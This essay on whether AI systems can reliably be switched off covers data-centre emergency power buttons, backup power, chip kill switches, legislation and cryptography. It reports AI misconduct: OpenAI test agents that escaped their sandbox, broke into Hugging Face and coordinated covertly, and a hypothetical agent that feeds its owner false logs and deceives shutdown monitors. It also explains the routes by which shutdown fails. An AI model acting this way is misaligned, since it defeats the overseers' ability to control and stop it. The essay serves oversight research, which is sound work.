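If the third answer is no advantage, the incentive to bypass is low. A slight or clear advantage makes the incentive "present", which means the designer should look for improvements. If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the incentive is high, and DGUV regards the machine as unsafe and ineligible for the CE mark. The assessor must use the result for the worst task rather than an average, because a bypass made for one rare task may stay in place for all the others.

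This method is now part of the international standard for interlocks, EN ISO 14119, according to DGUV's *MaSeM*, which describes a web application for carrying it out. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the current edition, covers reasonably foreseeable bypassing by hand or with everyday objects such as coins, tape and string. A designer therefore can't dismiss a taped-down switch as operator misconduct if the taping was reasonably foreseeable.

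There is little evidence that the ratings predict behaviour. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* describes a trial of an expanded version. Five safety practitioners in Quebec applied it to 18 machines and 37 activities, and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82%. But they chose machines whose safeguards people had already bypassed, so the trial could show that the tool was usable, but not whether it could distinguish those machines from others.

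The 2020–2022 survey is consistent with the reasoning that people disable safeguards more often when the safeguards interfere with their work. In the survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, which workers have to open and close. Only 14.9% said this of devices such as light barriers, which mostly don't interrupt work unless someone reaches into the protected area.

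Applied to AI hardware, the method rates a breaker that sits idle above controls that interrupt ordinary work. Staff have little incentive to disable an idle breaker in normal operation because doing so wouldn't speed up computation. Petrie's chip licences would do worse at a site that took 14 hours to restart after a power cut, since staff could save most of a day by avoiding the licence check. A permanently sealed enclosure would get the worst rating if technicians had to break the seal to replace a failed accelerator. Spare accelerators or a supervised way to open and reseal the enclosure would remove that incentive, and a faster licence server would remove the incentive to avoid the licence check.

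A good machine guard can protect the operator without costing the firm anything. An AI off-switch is meant to stop production, so using it costs the owner money, and no designer can remove that incentive to disable it. Lathe operators may disable a guard even though it protects their own fingers, while an AI off-switch would mainly protect people outside the building. However, the owner of a large AI cluster would probably have more safety staff than a small workshop. Respondents from firms with 250 or more employees reported bypasses on 23.1% of machines, against 37.1% in firms with fewer than 50.

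### The red button by the data-centre door

Many data centres already have a physical shutdown mechanism that their owners dislike. The emergency power-off (EPO) button cuts power to all the computers in a room and to its air conditioning, even if the room has backup batteries.

The emergency power-off (EPO) button exists because of the risk of fire. In 1959, magnetic tape stored too close to a light bulb started a fire in a Pentagon data centre, according to *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure* (2017), a set of slides from the engineers' association IEEE. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) responded with NFPA 75, a fire standard for computer rooms. The disconnection rule is in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, the NFPA's model wiring rules for the United States. Firefighters need a quick way to make sure that equipment has no power before they work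 around it. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* says the code is meant to protect people and property, not to keep computers running.

Most presses of the emergency power-off (EPO) button in data centres have had nothing to do with fire. EC&M's *2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment* cites data from the Uptime Institute, the data-centre association AFCOM and other industry studies showing that the button has caused almost ten times as many disruptions as it has had legitimate uses. One reason, according to IEEE's slides, is that people mistake it for the button that opens the door. In a survey covered in Healthcare Facilities Today's *Unplanned data center outages slightly less common, but still a challenge*, 48% of respondents named "accidental EPO/human error" as a cause of unplanned outages, but that category includes every other human mistake, so the figure doesn't show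 how common accidental presses are.

A ratio of ten to one doesn't prove the button is a bad safeguard. Emergencies are rare, so even a modest number of accidental shutdowns will outnumber them, as with the false trips in the reliability calculations. If the button saved one firefighter from electrocution, ten outages might be worth it. But the data centre's owner pays for the outages, while firefighters get most of the protection. These figures count only the times the power went off, not the times someone pressed the button and nothing happened, so they can't be used to estimate the button's probability of failure on demand.

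According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*, IT managers dread emergency power-off buttons as single points of failure forced on critical networks. Article 645 of the National Electrical Code allows a computer room to follow more lenient wiring rules, useful mainly for cables under a raised floor, if the room has a disconnecting means. A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules doesn't need the button.

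The 2011 edition of the code made this choice explicit. Mission Critical's *The 2011 NEC Brings Change to IT Equipment* explains that the rewritten article was "permitted" rather than mandatory, and that it introduced alternative ways to disconnect the power. The controls could also move out of the computer room, away from people looking for the exit. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* says a site with critical computing can remove the traditional buttons only if it has an approved plan for disconnecting the power, qualified staff available around the clock, suitable fire detection and suppression, and safe cabling under any raised floor. The local authority that enforces the code should approve all of these arrangements.

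This exception is better than tape over the button. The industry had a real complaint, and the code allows an alternative under conditions that address the original danger. But the exception replaces a mechanism that anyone in the room can operate with a procedure that a few trained people must carry out. That may be reasonable for a fire, since the staff want the fire out as much as the fire brigade does. It would be riskier for an AI off-switch, because the staff work for a company that would lose money by following the procedure, and they may be unsure whether the danger is real.

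### Nvidia's case against kill switches

The argument over switches inside AI chips became public in the summer of 2025. Members of Congress had proposed that exported American AI chips be able to verify their location. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system for someone other than its owner. The regulator cited the proposals in Congress and statements by American experts that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

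Nvidia denied that it did. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post on the company's website titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a switch built into a chip would be a permanent weakness beyond the owner's control, which hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. His main precedent was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. He said the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone is different because it is optional software that the user controls.

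He is right that any mechanism that can stop a data centre is also a way to attack it, and ordinary security rules account for this. Tarleton State University's *PE-10*, its version of a control in the American government's security catalogue, calls for both emergency shutoffs in data centres and protection against their unauthorised activation. The control also shows that security engineers respond to the danger by guarding the switch and putting it where authorised people can reach it, rather than by leaving it out.

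A wall switch is easier to guard, though, because an intruder has to enter the building to use it, and can stop only what is inside. With a switch in every chip, one stolen key or one design flaw might affect chips all over the world. Petrie's separate keys for each batch would limit the damage from a stolen key but not from a design flaw.

Those who propose chip switches have a good answer to part of this. Unlike the Clipper chip, which gave outsiders access to people's messages, a licensing circuit needs no access to the owner's data, and its design can be public. Petrie's scheme also has no "off" command to steal. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to block new licences until the old ones ran out, which gives the owner days to find another delivery route. Reber's objection is much stronger against a command switch like Forzani's, because anyone with its key and a way to deliver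 a message could stop the chip at once. Owners also already depend on a key they don't control, the one the manufacturer uses to sign firmware.

These replies rely on designs that nobody has yet deployed. Petrie and Aarne also acknowledge the risk of sabotage by a government, and that risk supports part of Nvidia's case.

The commercial objection has better evidence. Nvidia had to answer to a regulator in one of its largest markets over the mere suspicion of a switch, and a switch required by American law would give foreign buyers a strong reason to choose another supplier. Nvidia had an interest in saying so while it was trying to sell the H20 in China, which is a reason to check its security claims carefully, but the lost sales would still be real.

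Reber's distinction between built-in and user-controlled features allows a compromise in which each data-centre owner holds the keys to its own chips. This would address most of Nvidia's objection and still help an owner stop a misbehaving AI system. It would not stop an owner who preferred to keep the system running, and in the German surveys the people in charge of the machines often knew about the bypass and left it in place.

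## Data centres: power cuts, backup supplies and legal orders

If an AI company can't or won't use its own off-switch, someone outside the company could try to cut the data centre's electricity, which wouldn't require chip makers to cooperate. But data centres have a lot of backup equipment to keep the computers running when the grid fails, and American law gives officials no quick way to order a disconnection.

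### Backup power

A data centre has several power supplies that take over from one another. Normally the grid powers everything. If the grid voltage drops, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) moves the computers to batteries without a break. The batteries have to last only until the generators start. A transfer switch then switches the building from the grid to the generators, which can power it for as long as they have fuel. The cooling equipment needs backup power too.

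*Incident Review*, published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, describes the common designs for backup power at data centres. Some sites have central uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, while others spread units of 3 to 4 kilowatts among the racks. A 100-megawatt site would need 20 to 50 of the central units or at least 25,000 of the small ones. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

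A data centre's backup supply works in the opposite way to a fail-safe design such as a reactor's control rods, which drop when their power is cut. If the grid supply is cut, batteries keep the computers running while the generators start. To stop the computers, someone has to interrupt the supply between the batteries and the computers, as an emergency power-off button does, or disconnect the grid and keep the generators from running until the batteries run down.

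Data centres' usual tests are little help in checking whether a shutdown would work. Staff can test the backup supply by disconnecting the grid and checking that the computers stay on. A site could pass this test for years without anyone finding out whether the breakers between the batteries and the computers would still open to cut the power.

### When data centres left the grid

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then tried reconnecting it from each end in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so the attempts produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted more than 66 milliseconds, but nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

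Data centres with about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, although the utility hadn't disconnected any of them. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of sites at 60. According to NERC, the main cause was a control scheme that counts voltage dips. Typically, three dips within a minute move a site to backup power, where it stays until somebody reconnects it by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at that moment and didn't return for hours.

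PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, recorded another sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand on 17 February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. At 7.56 that morning, a conductor pulled out of its fitting on a line owned by Dominion, the local utility. Dominion's preliminary findings, published with Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), attribute this to overheating caused by badly tightened bolts. Within half a minute, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts had switched to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which about a minute later caused sites drawing another 1,099 megawatts to switch as well. The net fall in demand was about 3,800 megawatts, the largest PJM had experienced. The sites returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

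These events are strong evidence that cutting the grid connection won't, by itself, stop a modern data centre. Dozens of sites switched to backup power with no advance notice. But grid operators measured how much demand disappeared, not how many servers failed during the transfer, so the evidence doesn't give a success rate for backup power. It also covers only minutes or hours. To outlast the generators, an official would have to block fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel on site to run out.

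The American government has used this independence from the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run on their generators so that homes would have more power for air conditioning, as Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*.

Disconnecting large sites can also cause problems for the rest of the grid. Frequency and voltage rise when demand suddenly drops, and planners have traditionally prepared for the loss of large power stations rather than large customers. In 2024 the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz. Data Center Dynamics wrote that the surplus could have led to blackouts if nobody had acted, but NERC, which had the measurements, judged that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level. In 2026 the frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and PJM took nine minutes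 to bring generation and demand back within limits. Officials might therefore have to shut down several large sites in stages, which would give an AI system running across them more time.

A power line can still carry current after the utility disconnects it. Dominion found that one data centre had fed current back into the damaged line during the 2026 event.

Regulators have responded by trying to keep data centres connected. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write its first enforceable standards for large computing sites and submit them by the end of the year. Requirements to stay on the grid through short dips should follow in 2027. The rules are meant to protect the grid, but one part could help with a shutdown. According to Wharton, NERC's draft would register the owners and operators of computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at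 100 kilovolts or more. Officials would then have a list of the biggest sites and know whom to call. But eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators draw only about 10 kilowatts, so a machine that could run a leading model might use one five-thousandth as much power as the smallest site on the list.

### Six steps from detection to disconnection

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running. The examples are part of a broader argument about whether the American government could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. The paper puts the possible responses in order, with grid disconnection last because it is the most costly and least precise.

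| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm deploying the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
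| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data-centre landlords | Many firms must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

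Colgan and colleagues think the last step matters most in a moderate emergency. In a catastrophe, officials might ignore legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm builds an agent for commercial cyber operations from a licensed model and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and feeds its owner false logs. The model's developer has no control over the modified agent or the machines it runs on.

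The last five of the six steps depend on someone realising that there is an emergency. If the AI hid successfully 10% of the time, nobody would try the other steps, and the whole ladder would fail 10% of the time. If each step instead had an independent 10% chance of failure, all six would fail only once in a million emergencies. Colgan and colleagues also argue that safeguards could fail together. A capable system could persuade or deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out, and it would try to cause several failures at once.

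Even if officials knew about the danger and the location, the law would delay them. The white paper concludes that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Robinson Meyer explains in Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site over harm its computers are causing to people far away.

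The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has been using them to keep power plants running. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Trump directed the Energy Department to use powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. An administration that interprets those powers so broadly might also try to use them to cut off a data centre, but a utility could reasonably want a court to confirm that the order was lawful before disconnecting a paying customer.

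Cutting the power can work only if detection, the decision and the disconnection together take less time than the AI needs to establish itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents may move too fast for this. The weights of a leading open model are about a terabyte in size, which takes 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second. A court is unlikely to hear a case in that time. At 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take about nine days, but the connection could still carry more than a million characters of text every second.

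A limit on outgoing data could therefore give the courts time to act. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes such limits for a different purpose, to stop groups of chips from secretly taking part in a large training run. It says minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. The limit would have to be in equipment that the AI couldn't reconfigure, and it wouldn't help if a copy of the AI had already left.

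AI companies hope to shorten the first steps by automating them. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", using an AI monitor to watch other models. This could cut the time from detection to shutdown to seconds, but the procedure relies on software, and a system that deceived the monitor would also avoid the shutdown.

### Shutting down chips under an international agreement

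Governments that agreed to restrict AI development might want to be able to stop each other's AI chips in an emergency. Scher and Thiergart find that most of the methods they examined for verifying such agreements need years of research and development. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras at once if governments let them in.

By the same reasoning, staff can already carry out a shutdown by hand while inspectors watch, but chips can't currently shut themselves down after a remote signal. Scher and Thiergart say manufacturers would probably have to improve chips' protection against tampering for remote location checks. A remote off-switch would need at least as much protection, since a country that opened its chips and disabled the switches could continue computing while everyone else stopped. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about adding a secure processor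 beside existing chips, and estimate that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is longer because it includes the time needed to replace most of the chips in use.

Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips and small sites are hard to detect. However, an agreement that began this year would have to account for all the chips already sold, and an emergency shutdown would not reach any it missed.

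The harm to other users depends on how much of the building has to be shut down. Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical agent runs in a data centre that rents space to many customers. If it occupied one 100-kilowatt rack in a 30-megawatt building, cutting the building's power would stop about 300 times as much equipment as necessary. Some of that equipment might belong to hospitals or emergency services. Keeping important non-AI machines out of buildings with AI chips would avoid much of this harm and make officials less hesitant to order a shutdown, but owners would have to do it years before an emergency.

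Shutting down a single model can also hurt uninvolved users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later that month. The order took effect without a power cut because Anthropic complied and controlled access to its models.

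### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. The bill would give the government a more direct way to shut models down.

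The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a product containing one. It must offer that technology to others through an online service or similar means. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

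Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. DW noted that none of this requires a physical switch.

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

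- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage;
- the system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal its developer or operator hadn't intended, for example by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

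The last two allow the government to act before anyone is hurt, which is sensible if the danger could grow quickly. The exception for testing is harder to apply. The bill's sponsors cite the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Roll Call, OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the incident was still part of structured testing, or that the testing ended when the agents left the controlled environment. Congress would do well to settle this in the bill's text, since developers test their most dangerous systems before releasing them.

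An order would take effect without waiting for an appeal. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. This requirement favours an orderly shutdown over a sudden loss of power, which may destroy records.

The House of Representatives bill would largely remove the legal delay when a cooperative developer controls the system. It would do much less in Colgan and colleagues' example, where the mid-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million a year from the technology, the developer doesn't operate the agent, and the data centre only rents out space. The Secretary might have nobody to send an order to, because the bill doesn't authorise orders to utilities or landlords that aren't covered companies. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals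 generally for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

### A duty to maintain without a duty to test

The House of Representatives bill doesn't require companies to test their shutdown capability, practise using it or let an independent inspector examine it before an emergency. After a company confirmed that it had carried out an order, the government would verify compliance, by audit or on-site inspection if necessary. The Secretary would have general powers to investigate and demand documents, and could perhaps use the detailed rules to require tests. The bill also calls for published standards on shutting systems down, but they would be voluntary.

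Another clause makes the lack of testing more serious. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Some grace period is reasonable, because immediate fines would discourage companies from looking for faults. But the 30 days start at discovery, so a company that never tests its switch can have a broken one for years without breaking the law. Read literally, the clause might even excuse a company whose switch failed when the Secretary ordered a shutdown, if it repaired the switch within 30 days.

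Requiring an annual test would improve reliability far more than shortening the grace period for repairs. By the earlier reliability figures, if a relay fails twice per million hours, leaving each discovered fault unrepaired for 30 days would add about 0.0014 to the probability of failure on demand, while going five years without a test instead of one would add about 0.035. A software shutdown capability won't follow the same formula, but people still can't repair a fault in it until they know about it.

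The reporting rules also have a gap, because companies would have to report dangerous incidents, including an AI system interfering with a shutdown, but not a switch that failed an ordinary test. American nuclear reactor owners, by contrast, have to report an inoperable shutdown system. Under the bill, freedom of information laws wouldn't cover the confidential information that companies submit, and the government wouldn't have to publish totals.

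### Comparing the penalty with revenue

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it failed to maintain the shutdown capability, and up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed an order. The Secretary would first have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

Anthropic's securities filing reported revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The larger penalty is about 11% of that, and the smaller about 1%. If an order stopped all of the company's sales, complying would cost it much more in lost revenue than the maximum fine for disobeying.

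A smaller company that only just reached the $500 million threshold would have revenue of about $1.4 million a day, and the $20 million penalty would be nearly 15 times that. Setting the penalty as a percentage of revenue would avoid this disparity between companies, although a company could then argue about which revenue to count.

The 11% is only a rough guide, because revenue isn't profit and some of a company's costs would fall if it served fewer customers. An order might also affect only one model. If that model brought in less than 11% of Anthropic's revenue, the maximum penalty would exceed the sales lost by complying. But a suspension could cost more than the sales lost during it, because customers might switch to a competitor permanently.

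A company that disobeyed would risk more than the fine. The Attorney General could ask a court to intervene, and a company that kept a dangerous system running would risk lawsuits and the loss of its customers' trust. Those risks probably matter more to a large developer than $20 million a day. They would least deter managers who sincerely believed the government was wrong about the danger, because they would expect to be proved right.

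Some of the bill's supporters think developers will want working switches anyway. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says in an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from competitors. Customers may well pay for control, but they can't tell a working switch from an untested one from a description, so this incentive also depends on tests that someone other than the developer can check.

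### Other proposals and their status

Lieu's bill had not become law by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session between the November election and the arrival of new members in January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

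Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean among recent proposals to require AI kill switches, some of which they say would also let officials order companies to use the switches. Their guide doesn't discuss whether either bill would require tests or drills, but it recommends deciding how to evaluate and verify a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy announced a kill-switch bill in September, possibly the same Senate bill. Congress then had no timetable for voting on it or on two other AI bills, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

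Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in the same month. The headline of Hale's report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), quotes the objection that systems created in the United States would still be a threat. A national switch has that weakness, and step six of the Brown ladder can fail for the same reason. The objection is weaker in the United States, where several leading developers are based. Even in Britain, a switch could stop a dangerous system running in a British data centre.

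California has gone a little further, though it has not yet imposed a binding requirement. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up oversight of AI companies, pursue independent safety audits and advance a proposed kill switch, according to *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026). This revived part of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

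Five days later Newsom named four outside experts to advise on the recommendations. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists two proposals under consideration. One would require frontier AI companies to develop an emergency shutoff. The other would place independent verifiers inside the companies to check their safety frameworks and evaluations.

Together these could fill the largest gap in Lieu's bill, because people already working inside a company could watch it shut down a model and report whether the model stopped. The verifiers' proposed duties don't specifically include the shutoff, so California would have to add it and decide whether a test could cover only the software command or had to include the breakers.

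## Evidence on AI systems and what a capable adversary changes

Unlike a locomotive, a fuel tank or a reactor, some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

Failure rates measured on passive machines are a poor guide to how a safeguard will perform against an opponent that can choose when to act. An AI system can also run as thousands of copies. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around a safeguard. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 1,000 copies and over 99% with 5,000. If the copies can share what they learn, the rest can then use the same method. Findings about failures caused by neglect, such as flat batteries and untested breakers, still apply.

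### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Agents that should have been working separately also found a way to message each other and share their discoveries.

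OpenAI doesn't report that anyone cut power or disabled hardware, or that the agents tried to stop it from ending the tests. The incident is therefore not evidence for or against the reliability of breakers or switches in chips. But it shows that current AI systems can defeat software controls that a leading developer had tested and relied on.

It also shows how late a shutdown can come. The agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. The alert that led OpenAI to start stopping the tests came on 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access. Even a breaker that opened in a fraction of a second would hardly have shortened that delay.

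By 19 July the agents also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An administrator can usually start and stop the work on a cluster, so the agents might have controlled an off-switch that was only a command on that cluster. They would not have controlled a hand-operated breaker on its power supply. However, the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Cutting OpenAI's power would have stopped the models but not removed that code, which Hugging Face's staff had to deal with.

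OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that had done most of the damage, and restricted access to it, according to updates to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). The company also changed its rules so that staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes stopping the default when staff are unsure, much as a dead man's device does, but it works only if the monitor raises an alert.

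OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, but a day would have been plenty of time to open a breaker.

### The cryptography behind chip licences

An AI system that could forge a licence signature could keep its chips running indefinitely without tampering with them. Withholding licences from a few chips as a test would reveal the forgery only if the system was already forging licences for those chips. With switches that work by command, a forged command could stop chips that should be running, but a genuine command would still stop them unless the forger could also send the message that turned them back on.

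AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in signature schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, which the standards agency NIST was considering as a scheme meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, while working with a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

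The attack halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't work on the other candidates.

The usual remedy would be to double the length of the keys, but the owner of an accelerator couldn't do that if the manufacturer had wired the key and the checking circuit into the chip. The $100,000 cost is also worrying because it is 0.01% of the secret budget that Petrie imagined for his off-switch's main opponent. A mathematical weakness, once found, applies to every chip that uses the same scheme, whereas opening an enclosure gets the attacker only one accelerator.

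On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so the announcement doesn't show that any proposed off-switch is broken. They also said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. Someone designing an off-switch now would have good reason to use one of those standards.

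Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They can do this by changing software, but an accelerator with an older algorithm wired into it would keep that algorithm until somebody replaced the chip, which could take years across the industry. Letting the manufacturer update the algorithm would avoid this problem, but whoever controlled the updates could also remove the licence check. Petrie's suggestion of mixing several algorithms on each chip, along with some blocks that use no cryptography, looks more valuable than when he published it in 2025.

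Regulators may also struggle to tell whether a reported weakness is real. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Attacks that only speed up an impractical calculation are much harder to check. Mythos Preview also found an attack of this kind, against a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A regulator who received a similar report about a licensing algorithm might have to decide whether to keep trusting the licences before anyone had finished checking.

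Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at breaking codes just as the world is choosing new ones, so it can expose bad choices early. Designers of off-switches for AI chips could benefit in the same way, by having AI systems attack the candidate algorithms for months before wiring one in.

### Could AI verify a shutdown controller?

AI can also help defenders by writing formal proofs. Unlike a test, which checks only the inputs somebody tried, a formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

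The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library, and nobody could read all 180 million. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so it doesn't matter if the AI that wrote the proof makes things up. This is especially useful for an off-switch, because a data centre could let an AI system write proofs about the circuit meant to stop it without having to trust that system.

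The people in charge would still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification. The October proofs, for example, covered 239 test entry points, with inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the processor and operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They ruled out crashes and certain other errors under those conditions, but a library could pass and still give wrong answers.

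A shutdown controller should be easier to specify than a software library because it does much less. A few rules might be enough to specify one of Petrie's security blocks, such as a rule that the logic it controls never operates while the allowance is zero.

A very simple controller wouldn't need an elaborate proof, because a computer could quickly check every combination of memory and input. A circuit with 20 bits of memory and four input wires has 2^24, or about 17 million, combinations. Petrie's blocks each contain a 128-bit number, which rules out checking every combination, so they would need a proper proof. Tools for this are becoming available. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions that the company Harmonic already uses AI to verify hardware designs as well as programs.

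Formal verification could remove most of the logic mistakes that identical controller chips would all share. It wouldn't detect a worn latch, a coil wired backwards or a change somebody made at the factory. A proof that a circuit checks signatures correctly wouldn't show that the signatures are hard to forge. The specification can also be wrong, as it was for the alerter at Hoxie, which accepted an automatic horn as a sign that the driver was attentive. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but isn't reassured to hear that a system is verified, because it can still have bugs.

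### The off-switch game

Another approach is to design an AI system that has no reason to defeat its off-switch in the first place. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when this could work, using a simple model with one robot and one person. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is. It has a plan and three options:

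1. carry out the plan immediately, bypassing the off-switch;
2. switch itself off;
3. propose the plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

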